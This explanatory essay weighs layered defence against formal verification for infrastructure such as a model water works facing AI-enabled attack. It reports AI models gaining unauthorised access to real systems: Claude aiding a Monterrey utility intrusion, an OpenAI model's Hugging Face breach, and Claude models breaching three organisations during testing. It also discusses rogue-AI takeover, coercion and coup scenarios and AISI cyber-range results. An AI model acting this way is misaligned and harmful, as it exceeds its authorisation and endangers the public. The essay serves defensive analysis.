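# Layered defence and formal verification for infrastructure exposed to AI-enabled attack

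## What is being defended, and what do the two approaches promise?

Layered defence and formal verification are two ways to protect infrastructure from attack. Layered defence, or defence in depth, puts several barriers in series, so an attacker must get through all of them. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise statement of what it must and must not do, in every case allowed by a formal description of its surroundings. Both methods long predate today's AI, but they matter more now that AI systems can do much of the work of breaking into a network and can also write proofs.

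### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Physical assets include power grids, waterworks, pipelines, ports and telephone networks. Virtual ones include software that many of these share, such as operating systems and the code libraries that encrypt messages and check identities.

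Deciding which systems to list has been difficult. The Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top category. Partly because of such problems, federal policy has shifted somewhat from protecting particular assets towards keeping functions running when assets fail. Hardening covers both aims, since it means any change that makes a system harder to attack or limits the damage from a successful attack. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, so they would pay for most of the hardening, while the public would share the losses from an attack.

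Utilities depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards institute's handbook, describes the basic unit of these systems as a control loop. A sensor measures something physical, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor acts on the controller's command. These systems used to be isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software. Operators have since linked them to corporate networks and rebuilt them on standard computers and operating systems. This saves money and allows remote control, but it also means that a flaw in an ordinary operating system can make a power station vulnerable.

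Failures also spread between utilities. In one example from the handbook, the loss of a microwave link leaves grid operators unable to monitor or control part of their network. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes a blackout that affects water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

### A water works

A simplified water works has most of the features that matter. It has an office network, which carries email, billing and maintenance records and connects to the internet, and a control network, which carries readings and commands between the operators' screens and the plant. A server called a gateway sits between the two networks. It passes readings to the office for managers to see, and engineers can log in to it when they need to reach the plant. The plant has a storage tank, where a sensor measures the water level and a controller, a small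 rugged computer, opens or closes the inlet valve to keep the level near the operators' target. The tank overflows if the valve stays open, and if the valve stays shut, the tank drains and the town's taps run dry.

To flood or empty the tank, an attacker needs an attack path, a sequence of steps that ends at the valve. One path begins with a deceptive email to a billing clerk, runs from the clerk's computer through the gateway to the control network, and ends with a false command to the controller. Other paths are shorter. Remote sites often have their own connection for diagnostics and repairs, as Stouffer and colleagues note, and an attacker who finds it can bypass the gateway. Someone could also climb the fence and turn the valve by hand.

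In January 2026 an unknown attacker went part of the way down the first path, getting into the office network of the utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. *AI in the Breach*, an account by the industrial security company Dragos based on the attacker's files, reports that the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment before Claude, while mapping the office network, identified a gateway server as a likely way through to the plant. Claude then read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords, and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control side.

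### Who might attack

The Monterrey intruder belongs to the most familiar group, criminals and states that use AI as a tool. They want money, secrets or a military advantage, and AI lets them work faster and with less expertise. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, reported a similar view from a workshop of officials and utility operators, that AI lowers the barrier to entry but utilities already faced capable and motivated attackers without it. States may already have the access they need. US agencies have described a Chinese campaign, Volt Typhoon, that placed intruders inside American energy, water and port systems, ready for later sabotage. States hold back from using such access partly because they fear the consequences.

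A small group that wants to seize power is a different kind of opponent, because its members may already hold high office. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters. They might have exclusive access to AI that hacks better than the best human experts, and could use it to hack their own army's autonomous weapons. They might not need to hack anything if the AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants obey them personally.

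The remaining attacker is an AI system acting for itself, without human direction. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that defence planners have always assumed human adversaries, whereas a rogue AI would have different motives and might be impossible to deter or threaten. Two disclosures in July 2026 made part of this less hypothetical. OpenAI said that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, and that the AI agent then gained higher privileges and moved through internal systems. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents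 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. These episodes are good evidence that a model under test can attack real systems, but weak evidence about whether any model would try to take power.

An AI acting for itself might not have to break in either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers a case where a ministry or utility gives an AI agent access to military logistics or grid management, for ordinary economic or political reasons, and the agent then misuses that access. In the water works, this would be an AI that the operators had installed to run the pumps, and a more secure gateway would not stop it.

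### Why infrastructure matters to a takeover

An AI takeover here means that an AI system, or a small group using one, gains control over society that others cannot reverse. Infrastructure matters in such scenarios first as a target. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and a well-timed blackout or telephone outage might help them do that. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, an essay on an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such tools reduce the number of people needed to cause this disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that disruption in one domain can also weaken the institutions responsible for managing another, though it separates evidence that a mechanism is harmful from evidence that the harm could become permanent and existential.

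An attacker can also use infrastructure to coerce people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a crude version, in which an AI kills perhaps one per cent of the world's population to show its power and frighten the rest into submission. The methods it lists include poisoning water, damaging nuclear plants and hacking cars. A less extreme coercer might prefer threats that it can adjust. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* lists three advantages of cyberattack over bombing: the attacker can deny it, it costs little, and its effects can range from a brief outage to permanent damage. Deniability is hard to combine with coercion, though, because a blackmailer has to convince the victim that it caused the last blackout and can cause the next one, which gives investigators leads.

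*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that capturing the data centres that run critical AI systems would not be enough to control a country. The captors would have an enabling condition for a coup, but they would still have to win a contest over who governs and make the new authority effective, by coercion and some claim to legitimacy. The paper holds that nobody reaches those stages without a human political project. If that is right, an AI acting for itself would need human allies or some substitute for them. History also gives reason for caution about how much attacks on infrastructure can achieve. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied planners in the Second World War struggled to find the critical points in the Axis economies, and the resilience of those economies often limited the effect of raids that hit their targets.

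Hardening can help block some routes to a takeover, but it leaves others open, including persuasion, legal authority and access freely given. It is attractive because it protects the equipment an attacker would use to cause harm. A valve that an intruder cannot open is safe from criminals, plotters and runaway AIs alike, even if the attacker uses an openly available model with its safeguards removed.

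### What each approach promises

Layered defence is meant to make a successful attack unlikely, difficult and visible. At the water works, the intruder has to deceive the clerk, defeat the gateway, find the right controller and send it a command that it will accept. Each step takes effort, can fail, and may leave traces that give the operators time to respond. Layers can also limit the damage. The handbook by Stouffer and colleagues recommends that plants be able to fall back from full automation to manual operation, and Idaho National Laboratory argues for designs that limit the consequences of an attack, however sophisticated it is. For example, an overflow drain beside the tank still works if an attacker controls the valve.

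Layered defence depends on the barriers failing separately. If the office network and the gateway accept the same password, or run the same flawed operating system, an attacker who steals that password or finds that flaw can get through both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A spare part therefore protects less well against attack than against accidental failure. A second controller helps when the first burns out, but an attack that works on one will probably work on an identical one.

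Sources disagree about how much protection existing layers give. BlueDot Impact credits them with keeping infrastructure from collapsing daily. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* suggests that the restraint of potential attackers matters more, and calls the gap between what they could do and what they have done a "cyberattack overhang". Volt Typhoon supports the second view, since those intruders were already inside. At Monterrey, however, a password did stop the attacker, at least on that attempt. The disagreement matters because AI may give the same abilities to people or systems with less reason to hold back.

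Formal verification promises to make the class of failures defined by a specification impossible, provided that the proof's premises hold. For the tank, the specification might require that the controller never commands the inlet valve to open while the water is above a high mark. A proof covers every sequence of readings and commands that its premises allow, including any that an attacker has carefully chosen, whereas testers can try many sequences but not all of them. The specification can still omit a necessary requirement. A controller that never opened the valve would satisfy this rule but leave the town without water, so the engineers also need a rule about low water.

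The proof's premises make up an environment model, a formal description of the hardware, inputs, users and physical process. For the tank, it would include how fast water can enter, how far the sensor can err and how long the valve takes to close. If somebody jams the sensor so that it always shows a half-empty tank, the model no longer matches the plant, and the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold in practice but that nobody has proved. It includes the processor, the program that checks the proof, and the match between the model and the real tank.

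Galois, a company that works on formal verification, calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need" in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. The Center for AI Safety also thinks that proof could shift the balance towards defenders, but lists ways it could fail to protect a system. The specification may be wrong, someone may trick or coerce an authorised user, or an attacker may use a side channel, such as the time a computation takes, to learn secrets. Galois' claim is defensible for the property that the engineers have proved, but not for the whole water works.

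### Two senses of "expected cost"

When people ask how much hardening would change the expected cost of an attack, they may mean either the expected loss to society or the attacker's cost. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the harm it would do. The attacker's cost is the time, computing power and money an attack requires, plus the risk of detection. Neither includes what the defenders spend.

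Expected loss and the attacker's cost can change separately. The overflow drain reduces the expected loss from a flooded tank without changing the attacker's cost. A second password on the gateway raises the attacker's cost, but reduces the expected loss only to the extent that attackers give up, fail or get caught. A criminal gang might move on to an easier town, while an AI system that can run many copies of itself cheaply and is not deterred by prison might keep trying. It would still have reason to avoid being noticed and shut down.

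Expected loss is hard to estimate, partly because the size of the loss is itself uncertain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates a loss of $13.3 trillion, with a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, for a scenario in which an AI charged with national cybersecurity locks out its human administrators and severely slows hospitals, ports and other infrastructure. The estimate is based on a comparison with Hurricane Maria, which did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output in 2017. The comparison may overstate repair costs, because a hurricane destroys power lines that a lockout would leave standing. It may also understate the total loss, because a storm passes by itself, while the AI in the scenario resists removal.

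## How does layered defence work, and what does it assume?

A layer can keep an attacker out, reveal that one has got in, or limit the damage. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024), a training exercise about a fictional small water utility, has engineers sort their controls in roughly this way. The sorting matters because a barrier no longer helps once an attacker has passed it, but an alarm or an overflow drain may.

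### From the office to the valve

The simplest layer is to give attackers less to attack. At the water works, the operators can close maintenance connections that nobody uses, replace default passwords and take the controller off the public internet. CISA, in *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), urged utilities to reconsider the remote access they have allowed, and to move any essential connection onto a private network. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.)

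Engineers can also choose equipment with fewer functions for an attacker to misuse. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) describes a design team that considered a networked drive, which can run a pump at many speeds. The pump only had to be on or off, so the team instead used a relay, a switch that responds to a plain voltage. An intruder who reaches the network can still try to switch the pump through the controller, but there is no drive to reprogram.

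Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access its job requires. The billing clerk's account should be able to open billing records but nothing on the gateway. The program that copies tank readings to the office should be able to read the sensor but not command the valve. An attacker who deceives the clerk then gains only the clerk's access.

Segmentation applies the same idea to networks. The usual scheme comes from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control systems. As Trend Micro explains, engineers group devices with common security requirements into zones and connect the zones through restricted links called conduits. The water works might have one zone for the office, one for the gateway and one for the pumps and valves. The conduit into the last zone would carry only the few kinds of message the plant needs. The standard bases the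 zones on a risk assessment, according to Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3*, and allows compensating measures where old equipment can't meet the requirements. For example, a controller that can't check passwords might sit behind a firewall that does.

Zones are easy to draw on a diagram but may provide little protection. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, lists common mistakes, including a single firewall between the office and the whole plant, conduits that allow all traffic, and forgotten connections.

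A data diode is a stricter kind of conduit that physically passes data in only one direction. It would let managers see the tank level while blocking any command from the office. But the engineers could no longer log in through it, so they would have to travel to the plant or keep another connection, which an attacker could look for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, also warns in guidance written with foreign partners that a badly installed diode can disrupt the plant, for instance by dropping the acknowledgements that two machines expect from each other.

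Monitoring is meant to catch intruders who get past these defences. The same guidance recommends watching traffic at key points and regularly testing whether machines in the office can reach machines in the plant. If staff see something suspicious, they can cut connections in stages. In the agency's example, a fictional electricity company first disables access for remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then every link between the office and the plant. It then cuts the less important links to other plants, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

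Isolation also stops legitimate commands, so staff need to be able to run the pumps by hand. Physical limits are the last layer of defence. A relief valve opens when pressure in a pipe gets too high, and like the tank's overflow drain, it works whether or not anyone has noticed an attack.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the intruder has to get past four barriers, namely the logins on the clerk's computer, the gateway, the operators' workstation and the controller. Suppose also that each one fails to stop an attack one time in ten. These numbers are invented, but they show which features of a layered defence matter most. If the barriers fail independently, the chance that one attempt gets through all four is

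0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

Now add a 2% chance that a single flaw opens all four, perhaps because they all check passwords against the same server. The total becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0201,

which is about 200 times worse. The four barriers hardly affect this number any more, and neither would a fifth that relied on the same server. An overflow drain that failed one time in a hundred, and didn't depend on passwords, would cut the chance of a flood to about 0.0002.

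Attackers can also try more than once. Over ten thousand attempts that nobody detects, each with a fresh 0.0001 chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. If instead each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker expelled for good, the attacker gets about a hundred tries on average. The chance of ever succeeding falls to

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

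So even an alarm that misses 99 failures out of 100 can be very valuable. This depends heavily on the attacker being shut out for good. An attacker who could return under a hundred different identities would be back to about 63%.

The numbers above assume that each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but an intruder who has taken over the clerk's computer can often stay there while working on the gateway. An attacker who keeps each gain needs about ten tries per barrier, or forty in all, instead of ten thousand. With the same 1% chance of expulsion after each failure, this attacker gets through all four barriers about 71% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the defenders would have to catch roughly one failed attempt in four. Multiplying the odds therefore greatly overstates the protection that barriers in series provide, unless defenders monitor for intruders between them.

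The favourable numbers depend on four assumptions. The barriers must fail independently, the defenders must detect an attack before it reaches its goal, they must be able to respond, and there must be some way to limit the damage if they are too late.

### Do separate barriers fail separately?

The best-known test of independence comes from software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once, so the combination can be far more reliable than any single version. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

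Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

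Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the shared faults, since those that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people make mistakes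 in the same places.

Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misdescribed it. They had tested only one small program, and they concluded that voting might still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

AI coding tools have made the exercise easy to repeat, and the results look similar. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents built on 23 models and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Voting still cut the mean number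 of failures per million from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three.

A minority of the groups produced all the failures in that average. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions, but the other groups averaged about 416 failures each. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five versions of a program delivered less than half of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model. Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or rewording the instructions. For a utility, this suggests that two controllers running code from the same AI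 model provide poor diversity, even if the programs look different.

Applied to security, these results are too optimistic in one respect, because all three studies measured failures on test inputs that nobody had chosen to cause harm. If a shared fault shows up once in a thousand random inputs, an attacker who discovers it can send that input every time. The results are also too pessimistic in another respect, because the studies compared programs written to do exactly the same job. A password check and an overflow drain have much less in common than two versions of a missile program, and it is hard to think of one mistake that would disable both. I therefore expect more from layers that work on different principles than from several copies of the same kind of barrier.

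Testing cannot show whether layers fail independently when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, made this point about separately written programs, and it applies to the water works too. To confirm the figure of one in ten thousand directly, the operators would need to observe tens of thousands of realistic attacks, so in practice they have to look for parts that the layers share. The Australian guidance lists some that often link an office to a plant unintentionally, including login servers, clocks, backup systems and the physical machines that host several virtual ones.

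### The CrowdStrike outage

A defensive product can itself be the shared part, and it can fail without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules, and more than 8 million Windows systems crashed and kept restarting, as TechTarget reported in *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

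CrowdStrike, in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), traced the crash to a mismatch inside its own program. One part defined a type of rule with 21 inputs, while another part supplied only 20. When a new rule used the 21st input, the program tried to read past the end of the list of inputs. The program runs in the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed with it.

CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, and they all missed the fault. In the release tests, the stress test and the first few rules sent to customers, the 21st input held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so the program never had to read that input. A separate checker examined each new rule before release, but it also assumed that the program would receive 21 inputs. The layers seemed independent, but none of them checked whether the program could read the 21st input. A staged release would have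 let CrowdStrike stop after the first machines crashed, but it had none for these rules. It has since added one. By 29 July, about 99% of the affected product's installations were back online.

Shared products also make it more likely that many sites across a country will fail at once. Suppose a thousand water works each have a 2% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is twenty, whether they fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, more than forty will almost never fail at the same time, and neighbouring towns can lend crews and water. If they all depend on one flawed product, there is a 2% chance of losing all thousand at once, so an attacker who wants a national crisis would much prefer this arrangement.

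Utilities should still use monitoring software. Staged releases reduce the danger, but they leave some customers without protection against a new attack for longer. Using a mix of suppliers also helps, though a small utility may struggle to maintain two products properly.

### Time to respond

Detection helps only if the defenders can act before the attacker finishes. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in the trade magazine POWER, describes the problem as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He says AI can find and exploit a vulnerability within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. The comparison is a little unfair, because defenders can stop an attack before they have fully recovered, as long as they cut the right connection before the intruder's next step.

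Staff at Wright and Lampe's fictional utility need one to two hours to reach some of the pumping stations, so even an immediate alarm would not save a pump that an intruder can wreck in ten minutes. The utility could let software disconnect the station automatically, but an attacker might then trigger the alarm on purpose to cause an outage.

Once the operators have disconnected the plant, they have to keep it running. The target in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) is three months of critical service with vital systems isolated. In Lampe and Wright's case study, the utility has a contract that provides enough staff for two weeks of manual operation, after which it would need emergency workers. In a national crisis, every other utility would be looking for the same people. WaterISAC, in *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, adds that many water utilities cannot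 physically isolate every site. (WaterISAC shares security information among American water utilities.)

Isolation also weakens security in some ways. The plant misses software updates, outside experts can see less of what is happening, and staff carry files in on portable drives that may be infected. Isolation may also come too late. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA has told operators to assume that in a conflict attackers will already have some access to the plant's network. Cutting the connection stops an intruder from sending new commands, but it doesn't remove malicious code already in place and set to run on a certain date. For that reason, the Australian agency pairs isolation with plans to rebuild vital systems quickly.

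### Bounding the consequences

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, assumes that the digital layers will sometimes fail. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, who manages the laboratory's research on cyber-enabled sabotage, compares conventional cybersecurity to a treadmill. Attackers innovate and defenders catch up, which works only while the gap is small enough to close. Steffenson thinks utilities still need these defences, but that functions which must not fail shouldn't depend on defenders catching up every time.

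The laboratory calls its alternative cyber-informed engineering. Lampe and Wright illustrate it with a pumping station that is about to get remote control through a cloud service. The software company and the cloud provider both pass a security review, with good records on updates, encryption and monitoring. The engineers then assume that an attacker has defeated all these defences and work out the worst that could happen. They conclude that the attacker could switch the pumps on and off rapidly until they break, which would cause an 18-month outage.

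The remedy is a timer relay, a small device that can delay a pump's restart. It has no network connection, so an attacker cannot reprogram it remotely. The attacker could still turn the pumps off, but staff could drive out and run them by hand. Risking an outage to prevent equipment damage is a good trade for Wright and Lampe's utility, which considers an outage of less than a day acceptable and damage to essential equipment unacceptable.

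The effect on expected loss can be large. In the earlier example, the chance of a successful intrusion was 2%. If the relay reliably turns an 18-month outage into a one-day outage, the expected outage falls from about eleven days to about half an hour, even though the intruder is just as likely to get in. The estimate also becomes less sensitive to how good attackers become. If AI raised the chance of intrusion to 100%, the expected outage with the relay would be one day, compared with about eleven days without it at 2%.

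Steffenson argues that the economics increasingly favour such changes, because digital defence needs constant spending on tools and analysts while a redesign is closer to a one-time cost. That seems plausible for a cheap relay, although a utility has to buy and maintain each device at every station. It seems less plausible for rebuilding a large plant. Steffenson also concedes that operators have strong short-term reasons to stay connected, and that resilience is hard to value until a crisis. Regulators can partly change this. Idaho's environmental agency has considered cyber-informed engineering in its work on drinking water and wastewater systems since 2023, according to Water Online (2025).

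Physical limits also have gaps. Engineers have to think of a harmful event before they can design against it, and a device that prevents one harm may do nothing about another. The timer relay protects the pumps from rapid switching, but not the town from a wrong dose of chlorine. Some of the controls also rely on algorithms. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a database of examples, covers controls that act at the "physical and algorithmic levels". A limit written into the controller's software can fail along with the controller, whereas an attacker has to go to the tank to block the overflow drain.

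## How have layers and patching held up against AI-enabled attack?

Firewalls, login pages and controllers all run software, and nearly all software contains undiscovered flaws. Layered defence can tolerate these flaws if they are hard to find and defenders fix them before attackers exploit them. In 2025 and 2026 AI made flaws much easier to find, and repair also sped up, though unevenly.

### Finding flaws

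On CyberGym, an academic test of how well AI models find vulnerabilities, models found under 20% of the test's vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Searches of real software are better evidence, because a benchmark can only score flaws that somebody already knows about. Over six months, Anthropic ran its latest models on important open-source projects. The models produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had time to review about 6,000.

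By 2 November the totals had grown to 37,966 candidates and 6,376 reviews, and outside security firms had found that 94% of the candidates they reviewed were real flaws, according to Anthropic's public ledger (2026). Other people had already reported some of these flaws, and maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, are unlikely to fix some of them. The programme prioritises the most serious candidates, so the rate may differ for the 31,590 unreviewed ones.

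Public records show a similar surge. By mid-November they listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. Because the total has doubled, however, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 for 2026, and a utility can't easily tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

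### Fixing them

Large software companies have kept up best. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Other suppliers joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported that one release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

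Open-source maintainers have fallen behind on patching the flaws that Anthropic reports to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays figures showing that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Reports grew by about 21 a day between those dates, and known patches by about three. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

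The counts are imperfect. Anthropic removed many duplicate reports in November, which lowered some of the totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). In a critical review, VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

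An unpatched flaw is less dangerous while it stays secret, and Anthropic gives maintainers time to fix each one before publishing the details. But secrecy only helps until somebody else finds the flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models, which anyone can download, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models may be able to find flaws between September and December that only the best model could find in May.

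One maintainer's experience suggests that lack of time can limit the rate of repair. The programmer pancake maintains radare2, a tool of over a million lines for analysing compiled programs, largely alone and as a hobby. In October 2026 pancake signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers its models' findings without waiting for human review. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that 372 reports arrived two weeks later. Pancake spotted no false positives among them. An employer then gave pancake a couple of weeks to work on them, and pancake fixed about 200 flaws in four days with the help of several AI models.

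So repair can be fast if a skilled person has the time and tools, but in this case it was far from automatic. Anthropic included a suggested patch with each report, but many of the patches treated a symptom, overlooked a design decision or left similar bugs in nearby code. When pancake and the AI models searched for related problems, the list grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Pancake had also fixed everything an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year, so fixing one model's findings did not mean that the next would find little. This weakens the hope that AI will soon run out of flaws to find, at least in old and complicated code.

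Many projects have nobody who can set aside other work for two weeks. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that reports already overwhelm many projects, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with serious reports.

### Why plants patch slowly

If the flaw is in a code library inside the tank's controller, a maintainer's fix doesn't protect the utility until the manufacturer has built it into new firmware, the software stored in the device, and the utility has tested and installed it. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading can interrupt a service that has to keep running. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt it.

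Delaying any single patch can be reasonable. If a flaw has about a one-in-seventy chance of ever being useful to an attacker, and installing the patch means shutting down the pumps, an engineer might well wait for the next planned maintenance. But a plant that delays a hundred such patches will probably leave at least one useful flaw open, and AI helps attackers identify which flaws are useful.

### Giving attackers less to reach

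Defenders can avoid part of this race by removing access to code that a particular installation doesn't need, which Anthropic calls attack-surface reduction. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company had Claude map the code that outsiders could reach in 25 open-source projects totalling over five million lines. Claude flagged 493 places where attackers could reach more than they should. Moving that code out of reach or putting a check in front of it makes any flaws in it less serious, including those nobody has found.

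Eleven of the projects were services that require a login, and all eleven had code that a visitor could reach before logging in. Claude counted 93 unnecessary openings of this kind. This matters for the gateway at the water works because a strong password doesn't protect against a flaw in code that runs before the password check.

Claude also found 162 risky combinations of settings that the software accepted without a warning. In 94 of them, one setting switched off a security control. The oldest had been in the code for 21 years. For example, if an administrator required every client to prove its identity with a certificate, then turned on a second setting meant only to delay that check, the server would stop checking altogether.

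The security researcher Halvar Flake called attack-surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". It suits operational technology because an engineer can often switch off an unused feature without waiting for a manufacturer's patch. But some of the 493 issues need changes to the code, so those fixes still have to wait for the maintainers. An operator who needs remote access has to leave some code exposed. And someone has to find out which features the plant uses, which at an old plant may take longer than changing the settings.

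### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To measure whole attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps together. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used during the attack produced a similar gain in progress, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

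By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both the corporate and the industrial attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The tests began after the attacker had gained initial access, and AISI describes the corporate network as small and weakly defended.

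AISI then built harder ranges, and in December published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. This network has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models got through in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have more trouble getting this help. The results still count against any defence that relies mainly on the attack path being long and obscure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it argues that the pace of progress changes the risk for every organisation.

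Stronger controls stopped the same model elsewhere. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, reports an average success rate of 100% on its individual network-attack and exploitation challenges, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy and Irregular's targets presumably differ in how well their designers protected them. Before Astra's release, however, the company that developed it, OpenAI, said it could not rule out that the model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers models that can attack many hardened real-world systems without human help.

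Irregular also found that the ability to avoid detection had barely improved, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% on evasion compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems like good news for monitoring, since a completed attack on a range doesn't show whether alert defenders could have interrupted it. But an attacker who makes fewer mistakes leaves less for monitoring to detect.

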